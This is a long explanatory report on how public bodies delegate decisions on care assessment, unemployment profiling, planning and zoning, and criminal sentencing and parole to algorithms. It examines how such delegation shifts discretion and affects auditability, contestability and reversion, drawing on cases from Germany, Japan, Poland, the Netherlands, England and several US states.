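# Delegating zoning, sentencing and public resources to algorithms: institutional dependency and the loss of auditability

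## What does it mean to hand a public decision to an algorithm?

Public bodies have used computers to process decisions about individuals since the 1960s, and software now helps determine tax bills, benefits, traffic fines, places on job schemes and hours of care. An algorithmic decision system is software whose output advises on, limits or makes an official decision about a person or a place. Such systems range from a points table that a clerk could work out by hand to a statistical model that nobody could write down as a rule. What a government gives up by adopting one depends on the kind of software and on what officials may still do with the result.

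Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone, has had a stroke and can no longer wash or dress without help. Somebody has to decide how much home care the public will pay for.

An official can decide how much home care a person needs by visiting, asking questions, looking round the kitchen and talking to the person's daughter. One official might settle on ten hours a week and a colleague on seven. Both decisions could be lawful, because the law gives officials discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes in a particular case. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) traces the idea to the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who also counted choosing to do nothing as discretion.

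A points table can make a public decision, roughly as in Germany's care system, where an assessor scores six areas of a person's life. Self-care counts for 40 percent, and the total on a scale of 0 to 100 determines the person's care grade, which in turn determines their benefits. According to the consumer site Pflegekompass Magazin, a total from 27 to just under 47.5 means grade 2, and from 47.5 to just under 70 means grade 3. The care insurer BARMER says the law sets the points. In software, this would be a rule-based system, with weights and cut-offs that people wrote and that only change when people change them.

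Japan has used a learned model to assess people's care needs since its care insurance began in 2000. A local official fills in a 74-item questionnaire, and a program uses the answers to estimate how much care time an applicant needs. The program uses a regression tree, a series of branching questions with an estimate at the end of each branch. The tree is based on data from a 1995 study of care time, as *Persistence and irreversibility of care-demanding status* explains, and nobody wrote the conversion as policy. In the version described in *Relationship between Dysphagia and Home Discharge among Older Patients Receiving Hospital Rehabilitation*, an estimate of 32 to 50 minutes a day corresponds to care level 1 and one above 110 minutes to level 5. The minutes measure need, not the amount of care the applicant will receive. According to *Impact of home and community-based services on hospitalisation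 and institutionalisation*, the resulting groups do not correspond to clinical types of patient, so a doctor might not be able to explain a level by pointing to a diagnosis.

Suppose, finally, that the Japanese program refitted itself every month to the latest records of care given, which it does not do in reality. If its estimate for the woman is too low in March, she receives too little care in April. The April records then show few minutes of care for somebody with her answers, so the next refit lowers the estimate further for her and for everyone with similar answers. A learned model that keeps adjusting its own rule in this way is called a self-optimising model, and the cycle in which its decisions shape the data it learns from is called a feedback loop.

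### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a decision software takes over is separate from how sophisticated the software is. An agency can treat the score from a crude points table as final and ignore the output of a sophisticated model.

In the lightest form of delegation, the software is advisory, and an official treats its output as one piece of information but still has to make the decision. Goldsmith and Yang give the example of SALER, a program the regional government of Valencia uses to look for financial irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants use its alerts as a starting point and may discard them.

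Software can also set a default, a result that stands unless somebody changes it. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, a program sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Caseworkers had to write a justification only when they changed the program's choice. Japan's care levels are a milder case, since a committee of physicians, social workers and other specialists makes the final decision.

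Software acts as a gate when it controls which cases a person reviews or who may proceed to the next stage. The Dutch tax administration's software uses fraud-risk rules to select the returns that go to an official. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, point out that staff in such agencies handle only the cases the system rejects. Even staff with wide discretion over their cases may have no control over which ones they receive.

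In the most automated systems, the software decides, and no official sees the case unless the citizen objects. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. The tax system therefore decides most returns itself and passes the rest to officials.

An algorithm can have more influence over decisions in practice than it has on paper. The Polish program officially only made recommendations, but early figures showed clerks replacing its result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share of corrected profiles below 4 percent. A low rate alone doesn't prove much, since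 the clerks may have agreed with the program. But wholehearted agreement is hard to believe, because 44 percent of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate to clerks' lack of time and their fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, may also have contributed.

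Officials can also keep more discretion than a system's formal role suggests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. In Poland, some caseworkers who did not override the software's result had already steered it through the answers they entered, so counting overrides would miss their use of discretion.

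### Where the discretion goes

The standard account of this shift is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis. It starts from the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who in 1980 used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for welfare workers, police officers and others who deal with citizens face to face and have so much discretion that their habits amount to policy. Dutch student grant officials once worked this way. They knew many of the applicants, sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated parents' incomes when the parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts.

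Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, so the room for judgement kept shrinking. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 fixed the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the grant officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After another reorganisation around 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, other agencies' computers supplied the rest, and the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and maintain systems, manage production or answer complaints. Bovens and Zouridis compare the three forms roughly like this:

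| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports staff | Leads the process | Decisive |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

Automating a decision still requires discretion. Someone has to decide what a vague word in a statute means before a program can apply it, and that interpretation then applies to every applicant. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. Zouridis and colleagues also attribute this sort of power to data analysts and small teams of developers. One such team, at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, had its own building. It had no formal authority, but management largely chose among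 the changes it proposed.

Suppliers also get a share of the decision. Liu and colleagues note that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build a model, so they use a public one or buy one from a vendor, usually one developed for a different population or task. The jurisdiction then inherits the developers' choices about what to predict and whose records to use.

Whoever sets an algorithm's thresholds also shapes its decisions. Polish law promised help "appropriate" to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal ministry documents that the ministry had tuned the scoring formula until it split the unemployed 20–60–20 across the three profiles. The ministry later quietly moved the target to 15–70–15, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Work on the program had begun in June 2012, almost two years before parliament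 passed the law it supposedly carried out. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude, correcting Bovens and Zouridis, that the ministry and the employment service made the important choices, much more than system designers did. This is one case, and Zouridis and colleagues accept that ministers and top managers keep the formal power to approve what engineers propose. Still, it is a good reason to find out who chose the thresholds before blaming the programmers.

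Researchers have argued for years over whether software curtails officials' discretion or helps them use it better. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution and that, by relieving officials of routine work, it can free them for hard cases. That may well be true of an institution as a whole, but frontline officials seem to notice a loss. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023), a study of 549 Dutch inspectors, found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had.

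Who has discretion over a rule matters a great deal to the citizen. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, observes that a frontline official can soften a rule in one case, but softening an encoded rule requires someone to redesign the system. In the Netherlands before 1990, for example, a prosecutor might reduce a traffic fine if the driver could prove that a road sign had been missing. The automated scheme fixed the fine for a given excess speed, and Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed the reduction.

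Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they expect automation to go furthest where the law already has an if-then form, as a speed limit does. Software can apply a duty to give a frail person the care she needs only after someone invents the if-then rule that the law lacks.

### Why governments delegate

The obvious reason to hand public decisions to an algorithm is volume. No tax authority could employ enough people to read 11 million returns with care, and the Dutch child benefit scheme alone had nearly 2 million claimants in 2014. Zouridis and colleagues credit automation with much faster processing and far less paperwork.

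Scarcity can also push governments towards algorithms. When the Polish ministry began work on profiling, more than 2 million people were out of work, and in 2011 fewer than 13 percent of the unemployed had received a place on any employment programme. The existing law gave priority to groups that together made up around 90 percent of the unemployed, so it hardly ranked anyone, and local staff chose whom to help. The ministry promised that a scoring system would give better value for money. It also wanted control over job centres, and writing their software offered a way to get it, since the centres answered to local government and the ministry could not give them orders.

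The most serious argument for automation concerns fairness. Officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary, as they were in the old Dutch student grants office. Women received smaller grants because officials assumed that they could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university. A chance observation like that can't influence a program. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily, so a partly automated office may be worse than one with full automation or none.

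Consistency also has a drawback, which Bovens and Zouridis describe as a new kind of arbitrariness that comes from rigidity rather than bias. A program that leaves out a relevant fact leaves it out for everybody. Whether that is worse than the sewing rule depends on the case. Liu and colleagues sensibly demand that evaluators compare a system with what the institution would otherwise use, such as an official's judgement or a manual priority list, because no ideal decision-maker is available.

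### Audit, contestation, reversion

Once a government has delegated a decision, other people may want to check it, dispute it or take it back. Auditability means that an independent party can reconstruct and test how decisions were made. Contestability means that the affected person can learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and obtain a different decision. A system can have some of one and little of the other. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the country's system for profiling unemployed people and found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the profile that offered the least. Yet the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the program had placed them or to demand that a human review the placement.

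Reversion means going back to having people make decisions without the system. It can take far more time and money than starting the system did. According to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision in Michigan started a program that accused benefit claimants of fraud, and undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. An institution is in a dependency trap when reversion is still legal but demands more than it can bear.

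All of this is harder when outsiders can't see how the system works. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this. The first is deliberate secrecy. The Polish ministry withheld its scoring rules, arguing that the unemployed would game them, and the campaign group Panoptykon had to go to court to obtain them. The second is lack of expertise. The German points table is public, but Pflegekompass Magazin still explains it to relatives who can't understand the official notice. The third is the complexity of the model itself. A learned model may combine so many weights that even an expert with full access cannot give a reason for its result.

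Publication addresses secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for missing expertise, but neither resolves complexity, which also affects systems that don't use learned models. Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules in the Dutch tax and child benefit systems, plain calculations that programmers had patched for years, had become virtually untraceable even for IT experts. A self-optimising model also changes over time, so the version that set the woman's hours in March may no longer exist when an auditor asks for it in June.

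## How much of zoning and planning is decided by software?

Deciding what may be built on a piece of land involves three tasks. The first is drawing a zoning map, which divides a city into districts and sets what each may contain. The second is checking proposals against fixed rules, such as a maximum height. The third is judging proposals on their merits when no fixed rule can settle them, as when an extension might darken a neighbour's kitchen too much.

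Software plays its largest role in checking applications against the rules, and American cities such as Denver now buy commercial tools for this. In England, software has recently begun to assess applications on their merits. A tool called PlanAssist drafts a report and recommends a decision for an official to approve. Software plays little part in drawing zoning maps. Planners use it to summarise residents' comments on draft plans, and researchers have trained a program to lay out neighbourhoods, but there is no well-known case of a city letting software decide its zoning.

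How much of a planning decision software can settle by checking rules depends on the country. In *Here's how the government is using AI*, the journalist O'Malley contrasts England with places where a builder who meets the zone's criteria effectively has permission by default. In those places, a program that checked every criterion would in effect decide the case. English councils consider each application individually and apply policies that often call for judgement, such as requiring new work to be in keeping with the local character.

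Ireland also gives its planning officials a lot of discretion. An essay in The Journal, *AI could be the tool to get our inefficient planning system*, argues that software would make decisions more consistent, but concedes that the hard part would be replacing vague policy language with precise instructions. Rewriting the policy this way would move discretion from the planning official to whoever rewrote it, as happened with Dutch student grants.

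### Checking plans before anyone reads them

Denver has invested $4.6 million in SmartStart, according to CBS News' *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology*. The tool compares an applicant's plans and measurements with the city's codes and bylaws, then lists the problems to fix before the application goes to staff. It runs on CivCheck, a program from the company Clariti that Honolulu has also adopted. Clariti's chief executive said the city had complained that only 30 percent of permits passed their first review. The rest go back and forth between applicant and staff. One resident waited from March until about October for the city to look at her application.

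It is too early to tell whether SmartStart works. CBS News reported in the month of the launch that major residential projects took an average of 160 days to win approval, over three months less than in April. The tool had been running for a few weeks at most, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the permitting office the city had set up the year before. The share of applications that clear their first review would be a better test.

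SmartStart advises the applicant, and city staff still review the plans. Passing its check would become a requirement if Denver refused to accept plans that the software flags. In practice the difference may be small, because if the city's own tool reports that a staircase is too narrow, the applicant will probably redraw it, whether or not the tool is right.

### Turning paper restrictions into data

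Software can't check a planning application in England against local restrictions that exist only on paper. O'Malley gives the example of Queen's Club Gardens in London, where a 1981 restriction, called an Article 4 direction, limits what owners may alter. The government's Incubator for AI and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) built a tool called Extract to deal with such documents.

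Extract uses Gemini, Google's large language model, to read the text of the scanned document, including handwritten notes. The software then cuts out the maps, and an image model from Meta traces the shapes on them. Gemini also picks out street names, which online mapping services use to locate the area. Another model matches points on the old map to points on a modern one so that the software can position the traced boundary. O'Malley puts the average time at 1 minute 42 seconds, and an officer can correct the result by hand.

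Every planning authority in England now has free access to the AI tool Extract, as MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) announced in June. The government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) estimates that Extract will save the average council around 255 hours of manual work, roughly half the time the job now takes.

Other tools will rely on Extract's maps, though Extract itself makes no decisions about anyone. If it drew the edge of a conservation area a few metres out and no officer noticed, every later check of the houses along that edge could be wrong. A person reading a single application would have little reason to doubt the map.

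The government also wants planning applications in a standard digital form. In November 2026 it opened a consultation on a compulsory data standard for about 97 percent of application types, with rules due by mid-2027, according to Landlord Knowledge's *Government consults on planning application data standard* (2026).

### PlanAssist, step by step

PlanAssist, formerly Augmented Planning Decisions, handles householder applications, which are requests to alter or extend a single home. These make up nearly 70 percent of the roughly 350,000 planning applications that English councils receive each year. The government advertised the work as a £10 million tender in November 2025 (Planning Portal, *Planning news*, 2025). Bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts assessed. In February 2026 the £8.2 million contract went to Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British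 firm Faculty.

Suppose a family in Camden, one of the three pilot councils, applies to convert its loft. PlanAssist first validates the application by checking that all the forms and drawings are there, and extracts basic facts from them. In the June prototype, according to O'Malley, teams of AI agents did this, and each agent had one narrow task, such as identifying the type of house or finding the length of one wall.

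Next, the software looks for constraints on the site, such as an order protecting a tree in the garden. It then compares the loft with national and local policies and gives a view on whether the design complies with each. Maltby and Leow (2026), two Faculty directors, explain in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* that the officer can click on each finding to see the information behind it. O'Malley heard that Faculty also planned "judge" agents to criticise the other agents' work, and agents to pick out the points that need human judgement.

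PlanAssist also summarises neighbours' letters of objection. Maltby and Leow say that AI tools now generate such complaints and that volumes are higher than ever, so software increasingly summarises what other software wrote. A summary could easily omit the one good argument among many repetitive ones. The Planning Inspectorate, the national body that decides planning appeals, partly addresses this risk in its own cases. Its September 2026 guidance tells councils that summarise representations with AI to supply the originals as well, according to Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*.

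PlanAssist then drafts the officer's report, which recommends that the council accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. The draft includes the rationale and any proposed conditions, according to *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), written for Google DeepMind.

Finally, a qualified planning officer reviews the draft, edits it if needed and makes the decision, which may overrule the recommendation. The tool records each step. Larter and Thacker describe this record as an audit trail, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its result.

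MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes all this as administrative work and says that officers will still balance the competing considerations. That is hard to reconcile with PlanAssist's output, because a draft that calls a neighbour's loss of light acceptable and recommends approval already includes that balancing. PlanAssist is formally advisory, and officers keep their full legal discretion, which a confident officer may use freely. But because they now start from its draft instead of a blank page, the draft works more like a default.

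The ministry's long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions", but the ministry also says that a human planning officer will always take part. Both can be true only if the officer's part becomes very short, and a review of a minute or two allows little more than reading the recommendation.

### What the pilot figures measure

The pilots in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began in May 2026. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reported on 31 October that PlanAssist had cut the time to assess householder applications by up to 58 percent. *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, adds that officers approved more than 70 percent of the tool's reports without changes.

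These figures come from the organisations that build and promote PlanAssist. OKDIARIO points out that neither the government's release of 30 October nor the company's post gives the number of applications, the number of errors or how time was measured, and that nobody has published an independent evaluation. The company's post also describes the 58 percent as a maximum in one paragraph and as an average in another. If it was the maximum, the typical saving could be far smaller.

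The saving also applies only to the time an officer spends assessing an application. Suppose an officer spends five hours on the Camden loft. A 58 percent cut saves just under three hours, but the family waits about eight weeks, and for most of that time nobody is working on its case. Shorter assessments will reduce the wait only if they shorten the queue. They may well do so, since O'Malley blames delays on the fixed number of officers, but the pilot figures don't show that councils are close to the government's four-week target.

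The 70 percent figure has a different weakness. It counts all the reports that officers accepted, including any that were mistaken. It also means that officers changed up to 30 percent of the reports, but it doesn't distinguish minor edits from reversed recommendations.

The government is nonetheless expanding the trial to twelve more councils, including Ashford, Bristol, Newcastle and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses real applications. In June the ministry had expected to add nine or ten. If the results are good, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to all of England before the end of 2027, though councils will not have to use it.

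That timetable leaves little time to study the results before the national offer, because a 12-month phase announced at the end of October 2026 can hardly finish before November 2027. However, the staggered start would let evaluators compare PlanAssist with officers working without it in councils still waiting to join, the kind of test that Liu and colleagues recommend. Independent planners could then check a sample of decisions from both groups.

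### Officers instead of committees

A separate reform has changed who makes these decisions. In England, planning officers decide most applications, but committees of elected councillors have decided some, often because a councillor "called in" a disputed case. Each council used to set its own rules for which applications went to committee. Since 31 October 2026, a National Scheme of Delegation has set them nationally.

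The scheme divides applications into two schedules, and officers must generally decide those in Schedule 1. These include householder applications, minor commercial projects and housing schemes of up to nine homes on small sites. According to *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lester Aldridge, controversy, objections and councillors' requests cannot send these cases to committee. There are exceptions, such as when an owner seeks permission for work already done.

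Most larger schemes fall into Schedule 2. Officers decide these too, unless a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that the case raises an issue of local significance or another significant planning matter. Either can therefore keep an application from going to the committee by refusing to agree.

The government's main reason for the reform is consistency. Housing minister Matthew Pennycook told parliament that "significant variation" between councils "creates risk and uncertainty in the system", as Inside Housing's *Planning committee reform set to come into force this autumn* reported. Ministers also want committees to spend their time on large or locally important proposals rather than minor technical ones. Officers already made about 96 percent of planning decisions, according to Mondaq's *The National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*, so the change is smaller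 than it may sound.

The Local Government Association, which speaks for councils, supports faster planning in principle but warns that the scheme risks eroding the democratic role of committees. It argues that one set of rules won't suit every area and that councils should make their own arrangements. The government has promised a review by 31 October 2028, but the association wants it brought forward to 2027, according to WiredGov's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact*. Individuals who answered the government's consultation strongly opposed a national scheme, mostly because they feared losing local democratic oversight. Several councils voted against implementing it, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation?* (2026).

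The association's objection seems stronger for large developments than for lofts, since few people would want a committee of councillors to debate every loft conversion. But the small share of householder cases that did reach committees probably included many of the most disputed ones, where a second opinion is most useful.

There is no sign that the government designed the scheme and PlanAssist as one measure. The scheme is based on the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 and binds councils, whereas PlanAssist is a voluntary tool supplied under a software contract. Inside Housing's *Government delays planning committee reforms and promises review within two years* reported that the government had postponed the scheme by a month to give councils more time to prepare, which is partly why the two arrived within a day of each other.

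They still affect the same applications. If a neighbour objects to the Camden loft, the officer now has to decide the case, and the neighbour can no longer ask a councillor to take the case to committee. The officer may first read the objection in a summary that PlanAssist wrote. The outcome therefore depends much more on how carefully the officer reads the file.

### Who draws the map?

England's closest equivalent to a zoning map is the local plan, which sets out a council's policies on what should be built where. Councils must consult the public on it, and software now helps them analyse the responses. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) describes PlanAI, a University of Liverpool tool that the city and a neighbouring council tested on three consultations about planning guidance. It cut the work from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.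 MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on similar pilots, in which councils found the software most valuable when they combined it with well-structured data and professional oversight. Planners still wrote the policies in these pilots, but a poor summary could mislead them about what residents want.

Researchers have gone further and had software produce the layout itself. The best-known example is *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which treats planning a neighbourhood as a long series of moves, like a board game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores.

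The state, or the position on the board, is a graph that records the plots, road segments and junctions and which of them touch. Each action adds one land use or road to the map. The program first places land uses such as schools, clinics, shops and parks, and then decides which boundaries between plots should become roads. The reward measures how easily residents can reach services, how well green space covers the area and how good the road network is. Over many attempts, the program learns which early moves tend to lead to high-scoring layouts.

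Zheng and colleagues tested the program on artificial grids and on real communities in Beijing. Its plans scored higher than human experts' plans on the chosen measures. They also had people supply the overall concept and the program work out the detailed layout, which saved the designers a lot of time.

The program's win is unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise the score, while the people it beat were trained to consider many other things too. The result still shows that software can search an enormous number of possible layouts effectively. Whether the highest-scoring layout would make a good neighbourhood depends on what the score includes and how much weight each part gets.

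In a simplified, invented example, layout A scores 0.9 for access to services and 0.4 for green space, while layout B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If services count for 70 percent, A wins by 0.75 to 0.66. The land and the residents are the same in both cases, and the result changes only because somebody decided that access to services should count for more than green space.

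The reward also omits much of what planners argue about, such as rents, land ownership and whether current residents could afford to stay. Even the measures it includes can hide conflicts, because average access to services may improve while one estate loses its only clinic. A city that used such a program to draw its zoning map would have to settle these matters when it wrote the reward, before residents could see a map and object to it.

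## What do risk scores change in sentencing and parole?

For more than twenty years, criminal courts in the United States have used risk scores, which are numbers that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Officials use them to set bail, choose sentences, place people within prisons and decide on parole, which is supervised release before a sentence ends. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to Stevenson and Doleac's research on Virginia lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the practice in State v. Loomis (2016), as long as the score does not determine the sentence.

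The effect of a risk score depends mainly on what officials are required to do with it. Judges in Virginia sometimes followed their state's risk score, while judges in Pennsylvania ignored theirs. Louisiana's parole board cannot release a prisoner whose score is too high, even if its members favor release.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is simple enough to work out by hand. Its inputs include age, gender, number of prior convictions and type of offence (Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). Each answer is worth a set number of points. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18, and two cut-offs divide it into low, typical and high risk. Each band has a recommendation attached.

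The instrument resembles the German care table, except that its weights depend on how closely each factor correlated with reconviction in past cases. It is therefore a learned model, though a very simple and fixed one.

People still made many of the choices about how the instrument worked. The state's sentencing commission first had it predict rearrest, then switched to reconviction after critics argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling by the police. Outside auditors advised dropping the high-risk band because it was inaccurate, but the commission kept the band and raised its cut-off.

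Even a sound score predicts individual behaviour poorly. One common measure of accuracy is how often a person who reoffended has a higher score than a person who didn't. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders is right about 58 percent of the time. For comparison, Stevenson and Doleac built a far more elaborate model, with 1,000 decision trees and many more inputs, and it reached 59 percent. More sophisticated software would therefore hardly have helped Virginia's judges. Stevenson and Doleac note that other tools often do better because they cover a wider mix of people, which makes some comparisons easy.

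### Virginia's judges followed the score when it suited them

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range. Judges kept the final decision in both cases.

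*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how the recommendation itself affected sentences. Judges would have sentenced low and high scorers differently anyway, so comparing the two groups would not isolate this effect. The paper instead uses regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Defendants one point either side of the cut-off are very similar, but only the lower scorer is recommended for diversion. A sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off is therefore probably caused by the recommendation.

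Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the later appendix, the estimated difference is 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to more than three months. Judges also had wide discretion to refuse diversion, and they diverted fewer than half of the people whose scores marked them for it.

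Stevenson and Doleac studied more than 64,000 felony cases to find out whether the policy did any good overall, which a jump at the cut-off can't show. They compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, but judges had in effect shifted incarceration from people with low scores to people with high ones.

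This reshuffling did not detectably reduce crime, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people. Before judges had the scores, about 19 percent of eligible defendants were convicted of a new felony within three years. The estimated change afterwards was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The journal version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

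Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend most, so youth adds heavily to a risk score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences grew by 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In the 2019 version of their paper, the simulated gap in incarceration widened by 15 percentage points and the gap in sentence length by 53 percent.

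The 2024 article also finds that strictly following the risk scores would have reduced incarceration overall. That result depends somewhat on how one defines strict compliance. Of the four alternative definitions in the appendix, three lower the chance of incarceration by 7 to 19 percentage points and one raises it by about 5. Under most of these definitions, Virginia could have locked up fewer people by requiring judges to follow the scores, but young defendants would have been treated more harshly. I would not call the judges' departures from the scores errors on this evidence, because a forecast of reoffending leaves out how much blame a 20-year-old deserves.

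Other departures are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score, guideline recommendation and judge. Racial disparities widened in the courts that responded most to the scores, where judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Disparities did not measurably widen across the state as a whole.

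Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the sex offender score could only authorise longer ones. People just above its cut-off did get sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency, since judges are blamed far more when someone they release reoffends than when they jail someone needlessly. This is a guess, though several judges said in interviews that they feared such blame.

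Over the years Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less, which suggests they did not find them very useful. Earlier simulations had suggested much larger benefits. In one, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm deciding who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. But that algorithm replaced the judge, whereas courts normally give the score to a judge who has other aims. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a bail score did not make judges' decisions more accurate.

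### Pennsylvania's judges barely noticed theirs

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing instrument in 2010, and courts received one in July 2020. In between, the commission heard more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly hostile, and gradually removed the most controversial features. In the final version, judges see no score, only a small box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" otherwise. The phrase is meant to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might persuade the judge to choose an alternative to prison.

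Pruss interviewed 23 officials, 15 of them judges. Only two of the judges consulted the instrument regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Another judge could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk scores than most, so the typical judge may give the scores even less attention.

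Distrust of algorithms explains only some of this. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. But many wanted more data at sentencing, and a few were enthusiastic about a more detailed tool that their probation departments used.

Pruss puts more weight on how the courts work. Judges in different counties had their own habits for using pre-sentence reports, and none wanted to change them. In many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and ordering one could keep the defendant in jail for another 60 days or more. Years of compromise had also removed the information that some judges would have liked. The pandemic disrupted the training, but training may not have helped much, since one judge was attending an online course in the background while Pruss asked questions.

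Interviews depend on what people choose to admit, and Pruss openly campaigns against this kind of technology, but the commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports. The greater limitation is that the instrument had been weakened so much that its failure is little evidence of what the same judges would do with a plain number and a recommended sentence.

Even so, the two states show that a government can adopt a risk score without judges coming to depend on it. Virginia's judges used theirs selectively and then less often, and Pennsylvania's judges never started using theirs.

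Some Asian courts have tried software that affects sentences more directly. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a program that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape, though judges may reject its recommendations. China's Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place. In India, the High Court of Kerala barred its district courts in July 2025 from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Such rules protect judges' formal power to decide, but they can't ensure that busy judges use that power.

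### Louisiana made a low score a condition of parole

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University originally built the state's risk score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), to identify which prisoners most needed addiction treatment, counselling or job training. The project grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations and received a $1.75 million federal grant.

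LSU describes the underlying models as logistic regressions, a standard way to convert a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. If the sum is s, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−s), so a sum of 0 gives 50 percent and a sum of −2 gives about 12 percent. Cut-offs then turn the probability into a low, moderate or high rating.

The parole process began to include TIGER in 2018, at first as one consideration among several. According to LSU, a low score was part of the reason Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years. A worse score did not always prevent release. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences, came before the board with a moderate rating. ProPublica, which investigated TIGER with Verite News in 2025, reports that the warden praised Allen's efforts and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted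 unanimously to release him, and he was working as a truck driver almost four years later.

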